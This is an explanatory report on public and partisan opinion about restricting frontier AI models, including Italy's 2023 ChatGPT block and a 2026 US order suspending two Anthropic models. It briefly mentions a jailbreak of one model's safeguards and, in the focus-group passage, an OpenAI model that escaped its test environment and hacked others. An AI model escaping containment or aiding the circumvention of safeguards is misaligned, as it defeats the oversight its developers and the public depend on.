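Verasight tested such a cue in the same June survey. It asked about a law proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent who sits with the Democrats, that would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A random half of respondents saw his name. Support was 69% without the name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% to 48% when the name was included.

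If each version went to 845 people, half of the 1,690 respondents, the margin on the overall gap is

1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31/845 + 0.64 × 0.36/845) = 0.045, or 4.5 points.

This formula assumes a simple random sample. Verasight gives a margin of 2.8 points for the whole survey, compared with 2.4 for a simple random sample of the same size, so the 4.5-point margin should rise proportionally, to about 5.3. The 5-point drop is therefore just inside the range that chance could produce, and the true effect of the name could be anywhere from nothing to 10 points.

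Assuming Republicans were a third of the sample, about 280 of them saw each version, and the adjusted margin of error is about 9.6 points. The 11-point drop is slightly larger than that, so Sanders's name probably reduced Republican support, by anything from 1 point to about 20. Effects found in subgroups are often flukes, but theory predicted both the group and the direction of this one. On the same assumption, Republicans account for nearly 4 of the 5 points by which overall support fell. The name seems to have reduced Republican support without adding enough support elsewhere to make up for it, perhaps because 82% of Democrats already supported the unnamed version.

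The plan would change who owns the companies without restricting the release or use of their models. Republicans also have long-standing reasons to distrust Sanders on redistribution, so his name was relevant information about the plan. A safety test proposed by a little-known Democrat might lose far fewer Republicans, and nearly half of them supported even the plan with Sanders's name attached.

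A bare survey question may also exaggerate the effect of party cues in ordinary life. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues in real news coverage barely changed people's policy views, although earlier experiments with invented texts had often found strong effects. Real news usually includes more information about the policy, while Verasight's respondents saw little besides the plan and the name. The finding is reassuring for AI law, though a long campaign in which one party attacks a restriction every week could have a larger effect than a few articles.

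### How AI bills became partisan in the states

Legislators may divide before voters do. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, January 2026) examines state AI laws from 2019 to 2022, when the issue was too new to be associated with either party. In December 2021 the researchers emailed all 7,355 state legislators for whom they had contacts, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans were 65% of those who answered, compared with 54% of all legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

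65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called the social and ethical risks a major concern. But the sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a difference of less than about 18 points could easily go undetected, and these results are weak evidence that the parties agreed.

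The parties still differed widely over methods. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Pre-release approval needs both formal regulation and government expertise, since officials have to understand a model before deciding whether to allow it.

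Jacobson and colleagues then examined four state laws and identified four things that can trigger a partisan fight: how sponsors define the problem, what policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which older political dispute the bill is tied to.

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial software shows how the way a problem is defined can affect support for a bill. The software estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that it could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Some legislators disputed that the bias existed. The Republican sponsor then shifted the argument to secrecy, dropped the requirement, and kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked. The bill passed unanimously. Bail insurers, whose business shrinks when courts release defendants without bail, also helped the bill, so its bipartisan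 success was partly due to an industry protecting its business.

A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. It passed with support from both parties. Two years later, lawmakers strengthened it with an amendment requiring employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment. Because it also shifted the subject from privacy to racial bias, we can't tell from this case how much of their opposition was to the paperwork.

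Colorado's two laws had different supporters and opponents. At the hearings on a 2021 bill about discrimination in insurers' use of AI, ten insurance associations testified against it and twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups testified for it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, six academics testified for a bill on facial recognition, and only two people testified against it, one of them from the developer Clearview AI. Several Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

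The Colorado facial recognition law is the closest of the four to an access restriction, because it paused purchases of the technology by police and public schools. Its success with Republicans is encouraging for supporters of such limits, but the law restrained the government rather than companies, and many conservatives like limits on government. It also covered both policing and education, so the debate did not simply repeat old arguments about crime. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping", or attaching a new issue to whichever existing policy area gives it the easiest passage.

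A restriction meant to prevent attacks or loss of control would avoid the argument over racial bias that split legislators in Illinois and Colorado. Voters also seem to treat safety and bias differently. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans about reasons for controlling what AI systems produce for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). In both countries, support was strongest for accuracy and safety, and weaker for correcting bias or promoting a better society. But the survey did not randomly assign the reasons, and controls on a model's answers are milder than limits on its release.

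Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak law as a first step towards a stronger one, while Republicans accept it as a way to prevent one. If so, disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 could win support from both parties without making a stricter law easier to pass. The researchers studied only bills that became law, so they could not see how often party conflict killed a bill.

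In surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, Democrats likewise supported a broad range of AI policies, including rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, more than Republicans did. Most proposals still had majority support overall, with universal basic income the main exception. Those surveys, like the study of state legislators, predate the national fights over frontier models, so they are better evidence of where the parties started than of where they are now.

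### Growing gaps over AI companies and jobs

By 2026, the clearest partisan shift was in views of the companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also gained standing among Republicans relative to Democrats. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, so the newspaper's statement that Democrats have almost no favorable view of AI companies goes too far.

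Anthropic, new to the ranking in 2026, was the exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products earlier that year, but the company's reputation had not yet split along party lines. But when Verasight's June survey asked people whom they trusted more to judge whether a model is safe, 38% of Republicans chose the government and 9% chose Anthropic, compared with 30% and 14% of all adults.

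Views of regulators also depend on which party is in power. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that Republicans and Democrats are equally concerned about AI but differ on regulating it. According to The Washington Times, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told Pew in 2025 that they trusted the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI well. Democrats who support licensing in principle might therefore worry about a licensing office run by a Trump appointee, and Republicans might have the same worry under a Democratic president.

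The evidence on support for rules is less clear. Swartz reports that in March 2025 a majority in each party preferred stricter AI rules even if they made American companies somewhat less competitive. The parties differed clearly in the April 2026 poll, but its question mentioned losing the lead to China, which may put off Republicans in particular, so the results do not prove that opinion shifted.

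Jobs could also divide the parties. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that differences between the parties in AI use mostly reflect education and occupation. The only difference these did not explain was in views of the risk of losing work to AI. The parties' views of that risk were indistinguishable through 2025 but 4.2 points apart by the first quarter of 2026.

*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The survey found that beliefs about who wins and loses from AI already lined up with party preferences. People who saw AI as a threat favored policies to stop job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some automated systems, while optimists preferred retraining and education. Borwein and colleagues think politicians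 could easily exploit this division, though a gap of 4.2 points suggests that they had not yet exploited it much.

### Experiments that change the party or the reason

Nobody appears to have directly tested how a party label changes support for an access restriction. A direct test would involve describing the same restriction on an AI model to everyone and randomly varying who proposed it, or whether its stated purpose was national security, protecting speech, saving jobs or competing with China. Several experiments have tested parts of the question.

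*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) varied a candidate's party in a survey of nearly 6,200 Americans. Toscano and Stone conducted the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal preemption of state AI laws. Each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data-center power. Respondents said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

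Backing liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own voters. Republican candidates who wanted to limit state laws lost support in the 17 states where Trump had done best, but not elsewhere. Toscano and Stone added the comparison between groups of states after noticing differences in their first results, which makes that finding less secure than the one on liability. They also acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Their experiment measured views of the candidate, so it can't show whether a party label changes what voters think of the policy.

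Another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), told partisans about deceptive uses of AI by their own party or its opponents, to see whether they would excuse their own side. It also came close to measuring support for a ban by asking whether the development, training and use of powerful AI should stop immediately. In a group of 1,477 people who strongly preferred the Republican Party, 41% said yes. However, the experiment attached the party label to the misuse of AI, not to the ban, so it tests a different kind of cue.

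The largest experiment varied a politician's argument without naming a party. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Respondents read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and jobs, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

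The statements affected people on the left and right similarly. They also tended to move people away from their earlier beliefs, whereas party cues usually pull people towards their own side. But the effects were small, and when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups.

The statements also did not make people more willing to act. About 45% of those who read nothing were willing to sign a petition on AI. The optimistic statement reduced that share by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why parties have not made AI a central issue, since politicians gain little from a subject that makes their supporters less willing to take part. Their survey was about jobs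 and predates the events of 2026, so a dispute over a dangerous model or a sudden shutdown might motivate people more.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, the preference for safety over innovation was similar whether the rules covered the workplace, policing or war. But respondents preferred government to company control only in policing and war, and had no clear preference in the workplace. People may therefore accept government control of access more readily when the justification is security rather than economics, at least when no party is attached to it.

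Political consultants have reached a similar conclusion with looser methods. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions while listening to messages about AI. All four groups responded well to one story in favor of safety guardrails. It began with present troubles such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, went on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with possible catastrophes. Without a comparison group, these tests can't show how much support the story added, or whether it would still appeal to both sides if it carried a party label.

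*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a plan to separate the effect of a message about AI from the effect of who delivers it, by varying both. The messages were to cover racial bias, automation and the social effects of chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), an experiment registered in August, is designed to separate the influence of people's identity from that of the issue. It asks some people to think about their economic group and others about their cultural group before they give their views on AI policy. The planned sample was 600 to 800 participants, enough to detect a difference between two groups of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The 11-point drop that Sanders's name caused among Republicans is slightly smaller than that, so the experiment could easily miss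 a similar effect.

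## What people did when access was cut off: Italy in 2023 and the United States in June 2026

Most of the polls described so far asked people about restrictions they had never experienced. In two cases, a government order removed an AI model that people were already using. There is good data on what users did after Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023. For the American order against Anthropic in June 2026, there are public statements from businesses, investors and politicians, and a national poll that happened to be under way a week later.

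### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the president of Italy's data-protection authority issued an emergency order against OpenAI. The order used a power in the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, to temporarily limit the company's handling of Italian users' personal data. The authority announced the order the next day and said the block would last until the service complied with privacy law, according to the statement reprinted in VareseNews' *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023).

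In its published reasons, the authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its algorithms. It also objected that ChatGPT produced inaccurate information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI offered the service only to users over 13. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) later restated these two objections. Ten days before the order, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

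According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI responded to the order by blocking access to ChatGPT for users in Italy. The order did not require OpenAI to switch the service off, but the company presumably had no quick way to run it without handling those users' data.

On April 12 the authority gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet its conditions for restoring the service. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had to explain its use of data before people signed up, ask users their age, and base its training on consent or legitimate interest instead of a contract. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or deleted. OpenAI had until September to introduce stricter age verification. OpenAI made changes, and the authority lifted the block on April 28, as ANSA's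 *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported.

The legal dispute lasted much longer. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and on March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the fine, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court ruled that Italy had no jurisdiction over the company, and did not find OpenAI innocent. A regulator can therefore exceed its powers even when it publishes its grounds, conditions and deadline.

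### What Italian programmers did

Italy's block was sudden and covered one country, so economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere. They used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code and where anyone can see the dates of public contributions. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy:

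effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. It fails if something else happened only in Italy that week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published their first results while the block was still in force. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days, about half the average of 2.4%. They found no effect in the next three working days.

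That figure is very uncertain. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths. The two economists reported results for four measures of activity in two groups of programmers on those days, and this was the only one of the eight that was statistically significant. In eight tests, chance alone will fairly often produce at least one significant result.

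A year later, the two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used more than four times as many programmers and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of their work. However, programmers became about a third less likely to close an issue (a logged bug or request) on a given day. Without ChatGPT, less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. After a correction for the number of tests, the evidence remained strong for higher acceptance but became weak for more activity. One possible explanation is that in early 2023 beginners lost more time to ChatGPT's wrong answers than they saved by using it.

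A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed programmers for a longer period of four months. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced their output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's code 9.6% more.

| Study | Programmers | Compared with | Period | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
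| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | about 8,200 | Austria, France | 2 working days before and after | finished releases down by about half in one group, other measures unchanged |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | about 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before and after | no significant overall change in output, beginners somewhat better |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | output down 6.4%, beginners hit hardest |

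The last two studies contradict each other about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software work runs in cycles of design, coding and testing, so a window of a few days misses most of the effect. This is reasonable, though a longer window also includes more unrelated events. Their estimate is probably the better guide to a lasting ban, and even that is modest. Programmers would presumably miss a 2026 model more, since ChatGPT in 2023 could do far less of their job. Programmers in Italy also still had GitHub Copilot, a separate tool that suggests code.

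Many Italians looked for a way around the block. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In both versions of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a "synthetic Italy" built from the trends in other EU countries. Searches for VPNs were 52 points higher in the real Italy on the first working day of the block, and 21 points higher on average over the week. The points are on Google's scale of search interest, which is relative to each country and period, and are not percentages of all searches. Interest faded within days, probably because people had found what they needed.

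People who search for a VPN may not go on to use one, so the economists also counted users of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number connecting through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognize, rose by about 10%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. Many employers forbid such tools, so people probably got around the restriction more often at home than at work.

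The search and traffic data measure how much people wanted ChatGPT, not whether they thought the regulator was wrong to block it. Someone could use a VPN for a month and still be glad that the authority forced OpenAI to protect personal data. Some Italian developers did complain online about losing a tool they used every day.

### Nineteen days in June 2026

The American case began in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners because it judged the model too good at finding security flaws for general release. In early June the company gave access to about 150 more organizations and, after weeks of negotiation, offered it to the EU.

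Meanwhile, the government was deciding how to examine such models before release. Administration officials disagreed about how strict and compulsory to make the process, which delayed the president's executive order for weeks. A May draft would have let the government see a model up to 90 days before other trusted partners, but the June 2 order cut this period to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Officials would use a classified test of hacking abilities to decide which models the order covers, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

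On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted organizations, but with safeguards against its use for hacking or biological weapons. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards, or "jailbreak", and had warned of it. According to Politico, as cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

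At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as apparently the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips or other hardware.

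Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest which country someone is in, but not their nationality. In both Italy and the United States, the company went beyond the literal terms of the order because it had no practical way to comply more narrowly. Italians could get around their block with a VPN, but that would not work for models that had been switched off everywhere. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so its customers could use an older one instead.

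The government never published its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that other public models could do the same things without one. It also said that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially stop new releases. The best argument on the other side came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. It argued that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so the government had reason to worry if people could easily get past them. Nobody outside the government and Anthropic can determine how easy that was.

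On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. White House officials had asked it to hold back the wider release, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

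Around the time users regained access, Anthropic made several commitments that brought it into a much closer working relationship with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give the government its most capable models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It had already built a system to detect and block attempts to get around the safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

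### Who objected, and to what

Businesses complained first. On June 14 more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration asking it to lift the ban, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders" "without any real risk to justify it". Security teams had been using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former Biden White House official who now advises companies, said the order shortened the time they had to prepare.

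Investors worried about the financial effects of the precedent. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's interventions "hugely bearish", since AI companies are worth less if officials can delay their best products. Bove noted that Anthropic had particular reason to want peace with the government because it had recently filed to go public.

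The administration's allies in the technology industry were also unhappy. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, reminded Trump that he had promised a year earlier to win a race with China by favoring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote. Axios noted that Chinese systems had already matched the best American models in two cybersecurity evaluations. If so, cutting off foreigners' access to Fable 5 would have done less than the government hoped to keep such capabilities from adversaries. In the same article, Axios reported a surge in the use of Chinese open-source models but linked it to companies' efforts to cut costs, so it isn't evidence that customers switched because of the shutdown.

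Other objections concerned the use of nationality to decide who could have access. Security and engineering teams in American companies include many foreigners, and Gloster warned that a blunt rule could split those teams, slow repairs and push people towards workarounds that nobody can monitor. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of people using their AI tools.

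The same rule excluded America's allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost its offer of Mythos within days of receiving it. Governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7 summit in mid-June, but all the organizations that regained Mythos on June 26 were American. Chatham House argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone relies on, and that countries without access would fear falling behind. The paper quotes no allied government, so it is weaker evidence of allies' opinions than of their loss of access.

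A larger group of critics accepted that the government might have to restrict a model but objected to the lack of rules. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation and complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". OpenAI complied with the request to limit GPT-5.6 but asked for a repeatable process, saying it did not want this kind to become the long-term default. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group that favors new technology, predicted that companies would spend their time pleasing officials instead of customers. A cybersecurity lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government saw a threat to the voluntary testing that the June 2 order depended on, because a company that believes the government acted on inaccurate results has little reason to submit its next model.

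Civil-liberties objections got less attention in the early coverage than commercial ones. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, made an economic complaint to Axios: "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market". The Center for American Progress described the political danger more fully in August, warning that officials could secretly demand control over a model's output as a condition of its release. It said an administration with no public rules could also give its own party early access to a new model during an election and deny it to the other side. The think tank offers no evidence that either abuse has taken place.

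Some people in the industry welcomed government involvement. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought it was important as long as officials balanced safety and access. Josh Kamdjou, the head of an email security company, thought Mythos did not necessarily need to be restricted yet, but that a later model might. Even the executives objected in their letter that there was no real risk, which leaves room for a restriction where there is one.

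Very few of those who spoke up therefore rejected all limits on access, and many said they wanted rules. But the industry has been less supportive of specific bills. Opponents of California's SB 1047 attacked it even though it was published and went through the legislature in the ordinary way. Supporters of legislation can still use the objection to secrecy, because a statute would address it. It might not address Sacks's objection, since a slow and open licensing law might hurt the United States in its race with China as much as a sudden order.

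### Licensing without a statute

The most serious charge against the administration was that it had created a licensing system without asking Congress. The June 2 order had explicitly ruled out such a system. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes its statement that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

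The Center for American Progress bases this charge on OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the order to Anthropic. On July 8, Axios reported, the administration gave OpenAI permission for a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary scheme and declined to publish it. The think tank concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the government decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, as a licensing office does.

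When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is evidence that officials did more than advise on a voluntary test.

One weakness of the argument is that it treats OpenAI's cooperation as a result of fear. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the government on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's shutdown, and that officials stepped in because the model's abilities resembled those of Mythos. OpenAI might have accepted a limited launch even without the shutdown.

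Second, the June 2 order and the June 12 letter do not legally contradict each other, although the think tank calls the difference stark. The order states that the section containing the disclaimer does not create a licensing power, but this leaves in place powers that Congress had granted elsewhere, such as those over exports. The administration still broke the spirit of its promise, which matters more to a company planning a launch than to a court.

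Third, nothing in June made it illegal for another developer to release a model without permission, as true licensing would. But a company that did so could lose its product within hours, for reasons it might never be told. For a large American developer, this differs little from licensing in practice. A small company whose models are well below the frontier would probably notice no change.

The think tank wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It also asked for hearings and mandatory disclosure. By then, members of Congress had introduced the first bills on the subject.

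### What the public thought

In June, a week into the shutdown, Verasight asked Americans whom they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe. Most (56%) said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, while 30% trusted the government and 14% trusted Anthropic. Among those who chose a side, 68% trusted the government.

The question offered only the government and Anthropic as judges. Some respondents may have preferred independent experts, whom most people in Gallup's poll had wanted to do the testing. Someone could also choose the government over Anthropic while trusting neither very much.

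More people had an opinion about the general principle. Asked who should have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. So about a fifth of the sample could answer the general question but not the one about the actual dispute. Their answers probably reflected whom they trust with dangerous technology more than their views on export controls or jailbreaks.

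Many people had little reason to follow the story. About half had heard of Claude, Anthropic's AI models, and 9% of those who knew at least one AI tool had used Claude in the past 30 days. Fable 5 had been public for three days. In the same group and period, 45% had used ChatGPT and 46% had used Google's Gemini. A shutdown of either would affect about five times as many people, and there is no good evidence on how they would respond.

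The views of younger adults are some evidence against the idea that users will side with the companies. People under 30 were the most likely to have used Claude (13%, against 4% of those over 65), but they were also the most likely to give the government the final say (58%). They were also the most likely to believe that AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves (53%, compared with 43% of all adults). These figures describe age groups, not individuals, so the young people who had used Claude may have thought differently from the rest.

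That suspicion is a problem for Anthropic, which responded to the order by asking for an open process set by law. Only 9% of adults thought that companies make such proposals primarily to protect the public. Another 15% saw public interest and self-interest as equal motives, and a third did not know. Voters who want the same law as Anthropic may trust it less because Anthropic supports it.

Fewer people shared Sacks's concern about China than the government's concern about security. In the same survey, 51% of adults were very concerned about AI-powered cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and other essential services, while 25% were very concerned about the United States falling behind China. About half of adults under 30 were not concerned about China at all.

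Verasight did not ask whether the order went too far, whether the government should have explained it, or whether Anthropic was right to switch the models off for Americans too. Someone who gives the government the final say may still object to how it used that power on June 12, and most of the critics quoted in the press made that objection.

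## How developers and online communities respond

In late June 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that he had not seen anyone defend the government's new practice of deciding who could use a frontier model. A week earlier, a Verasight poll had found that twice as many Americans trusted the government as trusted Anthropic to judge whether Anthropic's model was safe. Both can be accurate, because the people who argue about AI online are very different from the people who answer polls.

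### Who posts, and what a sentiment score measures

The people with the most at stake in a restriction are the most likely to post about it. The June shutdown directly affected few Americans, since only about 9% of adults had used Claude in the previous 30 days and under 3% used it more than any other AI tool. Heavy users of Claude are presumably far more common on forums for programmers and security researchers, so opinion there can be nearly unanimous even when most of the public has barely noticed the shutdown.

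A few very active accounts can also make a reaction look widespread. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts protesting OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o and found that they came from only 381 accounts. X and Reddit add to the distortion by showing a post to more people when others like it, vote for it or reply to it, and outraged posts usually draw more replies than measured ones. Lai also warns that people write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

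Journalists and companies sometimes run the replies to an announcement through a program that scores each as positive or negative. With only a few dozen replies, the result means very little. For example, in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new AI models, the narrowest window before the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 held only 24 posts, so each post accounts for about 4 percentage points. If those posts were a random sample, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.25/24), or 20 points. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

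Tone is also a poor guide to what people want. Mowshowitz favors formal government approval of the most powerful models, but a program that classifies posts by tone would count him as an opponent of restrictions because he called the June policy "maximally terrible". Sorting posts by theme works better, but when Wu (2026) used an AI model to do this for 57,419 posts about GPT-4o in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 23% of them fitted none of the eight categories.

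Online reaction still helps show which arguments are circulating and who is organized enough to press them on a company or a legislator.

### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) described the lobbying and argument as reaching a crescendo by mid-July. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator led the opposition. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener (2024), wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that they used letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported an explosion of "online vitriol" after the Senate vote and a petition from the industry group Chamber of Progress. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, reported that dozens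 of founders signed Y Combinator's letter.

Readers can check the main claims against the bill's final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| Claim | What the bill provided | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse (Y Combinator) | Perjury, in earlier versions, meant knowingly lying to the state | False |
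| Misrepresenting a model to the new agency could mean jail (a16z) | The same perjury rule | True of deliberate lies, in earlier versions |
| The "kill switch" would in effect ban open-source AI | The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled | False of the final text |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse of published models (House Science Committee Democrats) | Developers had to take reasonable care over modified copies too | Partly true |
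| The bill would burden startups | It covered models costing over $100 million to train | Mostly false as to direct duties |

The fourth claim comes from House Science Committee Democrats, who wrote to Wiener in August that large companies would respond to the bill by no longer publishing their models. They left out that developers had a duty of reasonable care and that the bill concerned only catastrophes, such as mass casualties or attacks on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. But the bill's text did give them reason to worry. Before release, a developer had to test what others might do by modifying the model, and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk. Anyone with the weights can try to strip out the safeguards, so a developer that published its weights would have found it harder to pass its own assessment than one that kept control of its model. Someone who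 modified a model took over the developer's duties only if they spent more than $10 million on computing and passed a threshold for computing power.

Wiener was right that the bill neither required a license nor banned models above a certain size. But he overstated his case when he told startups that the bill did not apply to them, because many build on models that larger firms publish. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, objected more carefully in an August letter. It asked that developers and the companies using their models each have responsibilities that reflect what they can do to prevent harm.

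### Senator Hawley's bill and DeepSeek

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Technology news sites and social media users soon summarized the bill as 20 years in prison for downloading DeepSeek.

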